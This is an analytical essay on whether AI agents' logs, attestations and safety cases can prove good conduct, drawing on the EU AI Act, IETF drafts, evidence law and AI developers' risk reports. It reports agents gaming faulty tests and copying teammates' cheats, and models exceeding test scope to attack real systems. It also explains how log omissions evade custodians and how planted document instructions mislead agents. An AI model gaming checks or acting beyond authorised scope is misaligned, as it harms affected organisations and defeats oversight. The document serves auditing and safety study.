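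The Act doesn't treat a log as proof of good conduct. Separate articles cover risk management, human oversight and accuracy, so a firm with a perfect log could still break those rules, and the log might be the best evidence that it did.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them shortly beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The regulation left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) unchanged, but it lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements.

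Zhao's office agent would probably fall outside these duties, because the Act doesn't list summarising and emailing documents as a high-risk use. If the firm used the same agent to rank job applicants, the duties would apply from December 2027. Even then, Article 12 would not require the firm to show that nobody had changed the entry for tx-23.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards could add what the Act leaves out. If the Commission formally recognises a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Two logging standards are on the way. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Its drafters intend it for use alongside a risk management system, which suggests that they expect logs to inform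 risk assessment rather than replace it.

The European standard is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging. Both standards were still unfinished in June 2026, when Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international one had just reached its final draft and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft.

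The European standard is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, and the European edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), on 14 June 2027. If both dates hold, companies will have about six months with the published texts before the first logging duties apply. Until the standards are published, a product advertised as conforming to either one conforms at best to a draft.

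### The Singapore Consensus and NIST

In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle on auditability aims to ensure that agents' activity "remains reconstructible and verifiable". This is a demanding aim, because nobody can reconstruct an action that was not recorded.

The practices they cite are useful, but none of them guarantees that the record includes every action. Google advises operators to secure logs, since they may contain users' private inputs. OpenAI suggests giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, so that they can review its work without approving every step. Alibaba Cloud records each time someone creates, changes or retrieves an identity credential.

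Bengio and colleagues also describe AGENTSAFE, an IBM framework that would tie each action to a cryptographically anchored chain of evidence, "making the audit logs tamper-proof". The correct term is "tamper-evident", which they use a few lines later as if it meant the same thing.

Still, the report as a whole does not equate an intact log with good conduct, because keeping one is only part of what it recommends. Two of its other principles are that independent evaluators should test agents in realistic conditions before deployment, and that operators should keep checking that a running agent still has the properties it had when they approved it.

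The companion report also mentions two NIST projects that concern agents: a request for information on agent security, and a planned series of reports called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The overlays adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. That catalogue has separate controls for choosing which events to log, generating the records, protecting them from changes and reviewing them, so a hash chain alone can't satisfy all four.

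The catalogue's control on non-repudiation is worded less carefully. It calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed an action. A signature can't provide this, because a thief may have used the key. An overlay for agents would be a good place to soften this wording, since an agent's credentials may be valid while its instructions come from an attacker.

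### What AIMS requires of audit records

AIMS, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues on agents' keys and permissions, also covers audit records, which "MUST be tamper-evident" under its July 2026 text, *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026). The records must identify at least the agent, any user it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, the time, and any later withdrawal of access.

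This minimum covers authorisation better than conduct. For tx-23, it would require a record that the agent asked to send the email and that the authorisation server answered, but not a record of whether the mail gateway delivered anything. The draft also doesn't specify who must be able to detect tampering. A hash chain that only the operator holds might satisfy the wording, even though the operator could rewrite the chain from the start.

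AIMS distinguishes the log from the conduct. It advises organisations to judge compliance by auditing "observed behavior and recorded evidence" against their policy, so the record is only part of what an auditor should examine. It also advises operators to ensure that whole tasks can be reconstructed across different services, which would add records from outside the harness.

### What the Agent Audit Trail claims to prove

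*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' logs. It is an individual submission to the IETF, revised in August, and has no official standing. The basic format links entries in a hash chain, which addresses integrity. Signatures and outside time-stamps are optional, and an operator has to add them to give evidence of the signing key and the date.

The draft's most useful idea is that the harness should write some entries before an action runs. A log written only after the actions can't show that anyone checked them beforehand. Sharif therefore requires the recorder to log each refusal, and each decision to consult a person, before the action could take place. For high-risk systems, it must also write an entry before every payment, message or other change to an outside system.

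Such entries do not prove that a policy was enforced, although Sharif claims they "prove policy enforcement, not merely observation". Suppose the harness logs that it has refused to send an email to press@example.net, but a fault in the next line of code sends it anyway. The entry is authentic and came before the action, but the harness did not enforce the policy.

The log's writer also supplies the label that marks an entry as written before the action it describes. In the draft's example, a payment agent checks a customer against a sanctions list. The entry for the check carries this label, but it also gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the check ran. None of the draft's verification steps would catch the contradiction.

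To establish the order of events, an auditor needs times from recorders that the harness doesn't control. The authorisation server and the mail gateway provide such times for tx-19, the email with a proper grant. If both clocks are right, these times show that approval came before the email.

Deletion rules create another gap. Privacy law may require an operator to erase personal data, which would normally break the chain. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", a replacement entry that stores the hash of the erased one so that a checker can accept the break. An operator could replace tx-23 with a tombstone and cite a privacy request as the reason. The auditor would see that an entry was gone, but couldn't tell from the chain whether anyone had made such a request. The next entry's hash also doesn't cover the tombstone's own text, so someone could later change the stated reason without breaking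 the chain again.

Sharif is more careful about who writes the log. In the draft, Sharif warns that an agent recording its own actions could omit or alter them, and recommends a separate recorder for agents with verified identities, arguing that it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This holds for a recorder run by an outside auditor, but an operator that may face a lawsuit has an incentive to tamper with the records its own gateway keeps. An appendix partly corrects this by recommending that someone other than the operator, such as an outside auditor, keep a second, append-only copy.

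The draft's account of the law is unreliable:

- It gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk logging duties, although the postponement took effect more than three weeks before the draft's date.
- It tells readers that Article 12 requires logging to conform to recognised standards. That sentence was in the Commission's 2021 proposal and is not in the final Act.
- It presents as general duties four items that Article 12 requires only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by face recognition.
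- It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency. Both are logging standards. The full title of the second, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), ends in "Part 1: Logging".

Despite this, Sharif asserts that a hash chain "meets the record integrity requirements" of prEN 18229-1, which is still open to change. Sharif also claims that a continuous, tamper-evident trail "satisfies monitoring requirements" under SOC 2, a set of criteria that accountants use to audit service companies. The relevant criterion calls for a company to watch its systems for anomalies and analyse what it finds. Keeping a log amounts to monitoring only if a person or a program reads it. This is the clearest case among these texts of an intact record being treated as proof of good conduct, although the conduct is the operator's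 and not the agent's.

### Can the SCITT profile detect omissions?

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF architecture in which one party signs statements and a separate service keeps them in an append-only log and issues receipts. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies it to agents. The operator signs a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data, and sends it to an independent custodian. Like Sharif's format, the profile is an individual submission. The April version expired on 15 October 2026.

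Emirdag distinguishes intact records from good conduct more clearly than most. The evidence shows what somebody recorded and that the record hasn't changed, but it "does not attest to the correctness, legality, or commercial merit" of the action. The threat model also excludes prompt injection and misaligned goals. The profile is more ambitious about completeness. Emirdag writes that evidence must be "complete (omissions detectable)" to withstand scrutiny from courts, regulators and insurers.

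Before the custodian admits a record, it mainly checks that:

1. the record has the right format and all the required fields
2. it identifies the agent and the operator, and the operator's registered key signed it
3. the stated time of the action is no later than the time of capture, and the time of capture is within 300 seconds of submission
4. the record contains the previous record's hash and the next sequence number.

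Suppose the office agent sends three emails and the operator's capture software misses the second. The software numbers the first email 0 and the third 1, and it puts the first record's hash in the third email's record. The custodian receives two records with no gap in the sequence and admits both. An auditor who later runs the profile's four-step verification gets the result "VERIFIED" for each.

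The profile also allows the custodian to assign the numbers on arrival. This doesn't help, because the record of the second email never arrives.

Emirdag acknowledges in the security section that an attacker who controls the capture software could invent or suppress records before the operator signs them. Emirdag proposes keeping the signing key in separate secure hardware and relying on the custodian's checks, and argues that a gap in the record numbers or an odd timestamp would be evidence of suppression "even if the pipeline itself is compromised". But secure hardware only prevents the attacker from copying the key. It will still sign whatever the capture software submits, and a suppressed record has no number or timestamp for the custodian to check.

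The time limits are also weaker than they appear, because the operator supplies both the time of the action and the time of capture, and the profile sets no maximum interval between them. An operator could submit a record today for an action it dates to last week. The custodian's receipt includes its own admission time, so an auditor could spot the delay by comparing that time with the operator's date for the action.

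The profile does provide a custodian who holds the chain from admission onward. After that, the operator can't change or delete a record without detection, and the custodian can't forge the operator's signature. Emirdag warns that the two could still collude, and calls this the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system. The missing email shows a more basic limitation, because an email can be missing without any collusion, even if the custodian is honest.

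Two features of the profile could help with omissions if an operator used them well. Records can include references to outside systems, such as a bank's payment numbers, which an auditor could compare with the bank's own list to find payments that have no record. The operator can also choose how to capture actions, and a gateway that every email had to pass through would miss far fewer emails than a wrapper around the harness. But the profile allows an empty list of references and either capture method, so an operator can comply fully without making omissions detectable.

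The profile's legal section describes Article 12 as requiring "tamper-resistant logging", which the article doesn't require. Unlike Sharif, Emirdag adds that these comparisons with laws are illustrative and aren't claims of compliance. Emirdag's draft requires ECDSA signatures on a 256-bit curve and Sharif's makes them optional, so Valsorda's doubts about such curves apply to both.

The table compares the main texts. Only the AI Act is binding law.

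| Text | Status | What it helps to establish | Where it claims too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | In force, with high-risk duties starting in December 2027 | Completeness, for events relevant to risk and monitoring | Nowhere |
| Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues | Voluntary guidance | Integrity, and completeness as an aim | It repeats the term "tamper-proof" |
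| AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues | Draft adopted by an IETF working group | Integrity and authorisation | Nowhere in its audit rules |
| Agent Audit Trail, Sharif | Individual draft | Integrity, with key and date as options | Early entries "prove" enforcement |
| SCITT agent profile, Emirdag | Expired individual draft | Integrity, key, and date of admission | Gaps in numbering reveal suppressed records |

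### Claims about products

Some vendors describe their logs precisely. Amazon's CloudTrail records activity in customers' cloud accounts and can hash and sign its log files. According to Amazon's documentation, a validated file lets a customer assert that the file hasn't changed, or that "particular user credentials performed specific API activity". This wording leaves open who used the credentials. Amazon also says customers can show that CloudTrail delivered no log files in a given period, which is a narrower claim than saying nothing happened. AP2's promise of proof of intent goes much further, and its own specification doesn't support it.

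Companies that build records for agents also publish their claims as draft standards. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), written for a company called NordenSoft, describes signed records of "what an autonomous agent did". *Agent Action Capsules* (2026) is meant to answer "what did the agent actually do?", including in cases where something stopped the agent. If the operator's software writes these records, they establish what that software reported rather than what the agent did, a difference that is easy to miss in a sales presentation.

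A claim about permission is easier to support. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, by Munoz (2026), who works for Keel API, defines a SCITT format for signed permits like those described earlier. Whoever decides whether to allow the action also signs the permit, so the signer at least knows firsthand what it is vouching for. A buyer who wants to know whether the action then took place needs another record.

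A buyer can test any of these claims by asking which party observed the event and whether the log would look different if that party had missed it. If it would look the same, the product protects a report of the agent's conduct but can't verify the conduct itself.

### How courts separate authenticity from truth

Courts have long had to distinguish whether a document is genuine from whether its contents are true. In US federal courts, a party must first authenticate an item, which means showing that it is what the party claims it is. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a qualified person to do this in writing for a record generated by an electronic system. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file, which the person usually authenticates by comparing hashes.

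Suppose the firm offers its log in a dispute over tx-23. A technician certifies how the harness produces the log and confirms that the copy in court has the same hash as the original. This may be enough to authenticate the log without calling the technician as a witness. The firm's client can still object that the entry is unreliable or irrelevant. The committee note to Rule 902(13) explains, using a spreadsheet as an example, that authentication "establishes only that the output came from the computer".

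The EU's eIDAS regulation also presumes that certain records are intact without presuming that what they say is true. If a time-stamp comes from an officially approved service, its date is legally presumed to be accurate and the data unchanged since. Since 2024 the regulation has also covered approved electronic ledgers, whose records are presumed to be intact and in the correct order.

The hearsay rule deals with truth more directly. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial and offered as proof that what the statement asserts is true. US courts generally exclude it, but Rule 803(6) makes an exception for routine business records made at about the time of the event by someone with knowledge, or from information that person supplied. The opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the source of the information or the method of preparation was untrustworthy. Evidence that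 a harness silently drops tool calls, as SWE-agent did, could support such a challenge even if the hash chain was intact.

The hearsay rule fits agents badly. Under the federal rules only a person can make a hearsay statement, so courts usually treat a machine's output as something other than hearsay. That makes sense for a thermometer reading, but less so when an agent writes "I ran the tests and they all passed", because that sentence can be false in the same way as a human witness's. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. A court applying it would ask whether the method was reliable, which a hash can't establish.

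A log is also easier to use against its writer than in the writer's favour. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opponent offers it. If a court treated the firm's log as the firm's statement, the client could use the entry for tx-23 to show that the email went to the press. The firm would need a hearsay exception to use an entry that helped its own case. This difference fits how much the entries are worth as evidence, since an operator has little reason to invent a record of its own misconduct.

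Rule 803(7) lets a party use a missing entry as evidence that an event didn't happen, but only if the organisation regularly recorded events of that kind and the opponent hasn't shown that the circumstances were untrustworthy. To prove from its log that the agent sent only three emails with attachments, a firm would first have to show that the harness regularly logged such emails. The client could reply with the mail gateway's record of a fourth email.

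## How much of a safety case can rest on logs and attestations?

A court uses a log to settle what happened on one occasion, but a firm that wants its agent to work unsupervised has to argue about what the agent will do next. Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. AI companies now publish similar arguments about their own models. Logs and attestations can supply some of the evidence, but they support a claim about the future only when combined with several further premises.

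### A short case for the office agent

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. The claim has to define "safe", or no evidence could count for or against it. Suppose Zhao's firm claims that its office agent can email documents unsupervised because it will break the attachment policy in fewer than one run in 1,000, where a run is one task from start to finish. The firm argues as follows:

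1. The logs of 3,000 trial runs are intact.
2. A reviewer found no violation in them.
3. The agent therefore committed no violation in the trial.
4. The agent is therefore safe to deploy.

Step 3 needs three premises that the firm hasn't stated, and step 4 needs a fourth.

| Missing premise | What it says | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The logs include every run and every external email | The mail gateway delivered an email that the harness never logged |
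| Accuracy | The entries describe what happened | The harness logged the wrong recipient |
| Detection | The reviewer would have recognised a violation | The reviewer mistook a click in the chat window for a grant |
| Similarity | Future work will resemble the trial | A client's document contains a planted instruction, and no document in the trial did |

The firm can support the first two premises with the gateway's records, and the third by comparing each email with the authorisation server's grants. Attestation helps a little with similarity, because it can show that the same harness and model weights ran in the trial and in deployment. But neither attestation nor any other record of the past can show that next year's documents will resemble this year's.

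Step 4 is also flawed because obeying one rule doesn't make an agent safe. The agent could follow the attachment policy in every run and still send a client a summary with the wrong notice period.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose for now that all four premises hold, that every run has the same probability p of a violation, and that no run affects another. The probability that all 3,000 runs are clean is then (1 − p)^3000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so if the true rate were any higher, a trial with no violations would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 0.1% the upper bound at 95% confidence. They often estimate it by dividing three by the number of clean runs.

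The firm's claim only just passes. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 violations in a million runs, which a firm with confidential clients might not survive. The firm would need about three million clean runs to support a rate of one in a million in the same way.

In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar point about computers that control aircraft and reactors. If an observer knows only that a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about one half. Much the same reasoning applies to the office agent. An auditor who initially treats every violation rate as equally likely and then sees n clean runs should put the chance that the next m runs are all clean at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean runs, that is 50% for the next 3,000 and 0.3% for the next million.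 An auditor with other good evidence about the agent can be more optimistic, but the added confidence comes from that evidence, not from the logs.

The bound becomes much looser when an assumption fails.

| What is different about the 3,000 clean runs | What they still allow, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The reviewer notices only half of all violations | Violations in about 0.2% of runs |
| Only 60 runs gave the agent any occasion to break the policy | Violations in about 5% of such runs |
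| They came from 30 teams of 100 agents, and all the agents in a team behave alike | Violations by about 9.5% of teams |

Missing logs can weaken a safety case even more. If the firm did 3,300 runs and 300 logs are missing, the agent could have broken the policy in all 300, or about 9% of the trial's runs. A tamper-evident log can help if the firm commits to the number of runs beforehand and seals a start marker for each one, because the firm then can't drop the runs that went badly without being detected.

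Several of these assumptions usually fail for agents. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a document that misleads one copy will probably mislead others. Attackers also choose documents deliberately, and one who finds a planted instruction that works can send it to the agent a thousand times. The rate may also change when the model's provider updates the model or the firm connects a new tool.

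### Agents that read one another's work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how much agents' conduct depends on what other agents have done. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct solution would fail. Each agent also had instructions not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

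When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of the code each member submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A firm that tested these agents one at a time could have truthfully reported a rate of 7%, with intact logs to support it. Attestation would have confirmed that the teams ran the same model, and the rule against cheating hadn't changed. But the similarity premise was false because agents in teams could read one another's work.

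An auditor would need the exact instructions from the trial as well as a record of what the agents did, because even one sentence in the instructions can greatly change how often agents cheat. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that had an empty team file and no such sentence.

The experiments also show a risk in keeping shared records at all. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. Even a correct record of a violation and its rejection gave other agents a method to copy. An operator that lets agents read its log may want to hide rejected work from them.

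Seeing a cheat sometimes affected how agents behaved on later problems. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation and found its team file empty, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if the first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In large networks, where no cheat was labeled "accepted", all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

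Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. By the same arithmetic as before, 84 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3.5%, or higher if many of the runs repeated the same problems.

The results are strong evidence that a safety case for a team of agents needs trials of the team, but the 94% figure is not a forecast for office agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the agents used the same model.

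### What Anthropic's risk reports take from records

The risk reports Anthropic publishes on its models are much like safety cases. They cover catastrophic risks, including misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set conditions that a later model had to meet before the same argument could cover it. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The office agent's safety case has no such conditions, so a reader can't tell when it stops applying.

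Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that a model would sabotage its work inside an organisation as "very low but not negligible". It listed internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's aims as the current safeguards. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August builds this part of its argument from eight claims. Much of the argument depends on the first, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without being noticed. Anthropic has seen no severe, widespread misalignment in its models and treats this as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if a misaligned model would probably have left signs. The office agent's case lacked this premise about detection, and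 Anthropic deserves credit for stating it and defending it separately.

For harm that people could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors, that the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and that staff would then probably limit the damage. Suppose a model makes five attempts, each with a 90% chance of happening in a monitored place, and the monitoring detects half of the attempts made there. The chance of at least one detection is then 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.5)^5, or about 95%.

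This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the model made all five through one unmonitored route, the chance of detection would be zero. Detection after the fact also does little for harm that nobody can undo, so Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

Anthropic has disclosed gaps in its monitoring. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company ran filters against biological weapons on its models, but not on traffic through its human feedback platforms. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging there for eleven months, during about 133 million exchanges. The raw transcripts survived, but they did not reach anyone responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic later had a model search them, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from the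 company's own teams or from deliberate testing.

The August report had other gaps. It disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also published the report before reviewing the transcripts of a British government test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal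 a higher risk if there was one. They also saw examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. METR accepted an argument of the first kind. Records of past conduct mainly support the other two, and METR found those parts weak. As models become more capable, the argument from inability will weaken, and developers will have to rely more on monitoring that outsiders already doubt.

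METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but made no redactions.

An earlier review, published by METR (2026) in May, had a similar outcome. It examined the part of the February report about AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests of the model, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". An auditor who treats a missing log entry as proof that nothing happened makes the same mistake.

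### What the records showed after agents left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Willison (2026) quotes the detailed count of six runs out of 141,006.

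In the tests, a model tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner was to blame.

Anthropic could afterwards use the transcripts to identify the models and the organisations affected. At least two of the three organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. The transcripts also showed how each model responded to signs that its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was real and carried on, Mythos 5 noticed the signs but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased model stopped.

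But the transcripts hadn't prevented anything, and apparently nobody had searched them for this problem until another company reported its own. The first search also missed a group of transcripts from tests that had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found this group in August while preparing material for METR, and it included a fourth incident, from January. The record of that incident had existed for about seven months, and a hash chain would have kept it intact without bringing it to anyone's attention.

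Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of a search method, because a method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

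Outsiders also have to trust that Anthropic searched everything. If an independent party had held checkpoints for the transcripts from before July, METR could have confirmed that nobody had altered or removed any transcript those checkpoints covered. It still could not have confirmed that Anthropic had logged every test.

A separate incident shows how much a violation rate depends on which runs are counted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

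Nine in 43 is about one in five, and six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Some of the difference comes from the model and the exercise, since the larger group covered many models and tests. Much of the rest is probably due to differences in opportunity. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it believed the model could have obtained internet access, but in many of them the model may never have done so. Runs in which a model cannot reach a real system are poor evidence of what it would do if it could, and including them in a safety case would make the model look far safer than it is.

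These incidents may overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use. In all these tests, the models ran without the security filters that Anthropic applies to its released models, so the incidents may exaggerate the risk to customers. Anthropic also put two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. It reports that they took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at concerning rates, and only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The company is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems, and an intact log of the simulation can't resolve that uncertainty.

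The causes were not entirely new either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's earlier system cards had already described both tendencies. Despite this evidence, the tests still depended on a network setting that nobody had checked properly.

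### Verifying agreements on AI development

Governments or companies may agree to limit how they develop AI, for example by capping the computation used to train a model. Each party would then want evidence that the others were complying. Attested hardware and logged training runs could provide some of that evidence, though their designers mostly make narrower claims for them than "this model is safe".

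Yonadav Shavit proposed one such design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three parts:

1. Software built into AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors track the supply of chips so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of them.

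Random checks work well in this design because a large training run occupies many chips. If a forbidden run uses 1% of a company's tracked chips, an inspector who examines snapshots from 300 of them chosen at random during the run has about a 5% chance of missing it (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But the inspector will always miss a run on untracked chips. The third part of the design therefore supplies the coverage that no individual log can guarantee, as the mail gateway does in Zhao's example.

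Shavit's main goal is high confidence that nobody uses large quantities of specialised chips for a training run that breaks the agreed rules. The design deliberately excludes consumer devices. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues similarly limit their analysis to AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips. Their six layers of verification extend beyond the chips to include separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes.

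Training data is harder to verify than the amount of computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, describes how a developer could convince an inspector that particular data had produced a given set of weights. In one method, the developer commits to the source of its random numbers before training. This could make it harder to plant the kind of backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues described, where an attacker tampers only with those numbers. But even with a complete and accurate list of the training data, an inspector couldn't tell from it how the model will behave.

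What remains unknown depends on the rule in the agreement.

| Rule | What records and hardware could verify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training computation | How much computation the tracked chips performed | Runs on untracked chips |
| A ban on certain training data | That the declared data produced these weights | Whether the model gained the same ability from other data |
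| Safety tests before release | That the tests ran on these weights, and the scores | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests |
| A limit on the pace of progress | Scores and dates for each model | Whether the scores measure progress well |

A cap on computation is the rule best suited to this kind of verification because it limits the computation itself. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can behave very differently, so a party that fully complies with the cap might still produce a dangerous model. Proofs of inference, which Anthropic has suggested for checking limits on the pace of development, also can't show that a model is safe.

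Required safety tests bear more directly on conduct. A developer could use an attested machine to show that it ran the agreed tests on the released weights and didn't alter the scores. The other parties would also need evidence that the developer hadn't run the tests 20 times and reported only the best result. Even then, they would rely on the same similarity premise as the firm with the office agent.

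A limit on pace would be the hardest to verify, as a recent attempt to measure pace suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal benchmark scores, measurements from training runs and interviews with staff. According to Brinsa's summary, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The main analysis of the scores gave 1.9 times, but other plausible assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If an agreement had set the limit at double the earlier pace, either side of a dispute could have used these records to support its case, even if every score was authentic.

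Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and calls this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". They could notice things that chips don't record, such as a decision to skip a test. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last objection seems the most serious, because evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill can't easily insist on seeing a record it would rather not show them.

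Confidentiality is another obstacle. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could publish hashes of the redacted documents now, so that a regulator with the power to demand the documents later could confirm that they hadn't changed. Until then, the public must rely on METR's account of what they contain.

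## What must be added before a claim about an agent's conduct can be checked?

Even an auditor with full access to an operator's records can't check a claim that is too vague. The firm in Zhao's example says publicly that a person approves every external email. If a client asked about the email to press@example.net, the firm could reply that Alvarez's click in the chat window was an approval, and the public statement wouldn't rule that out.

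### From a statement to a claim

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict, and if the auditor can obtain the records it names. The idea comes from professional assurance. Before accepting a job, an accountant asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence will be available. Zhao rewrites the firm's statement as follows:

| Element | The firm's claim |
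|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
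| Decision rule | One proven violation contradicts the claim, and support requires evidence that the records include every such email and that each one complied |

The new claim is narrower than the public statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents. The firm has to set these details in advance, because an operator who had seen the records could choose a quiet month or count clicks as approval. A claim such as "our agent is safe" can't be checked, since it specifies no policy, period or records.

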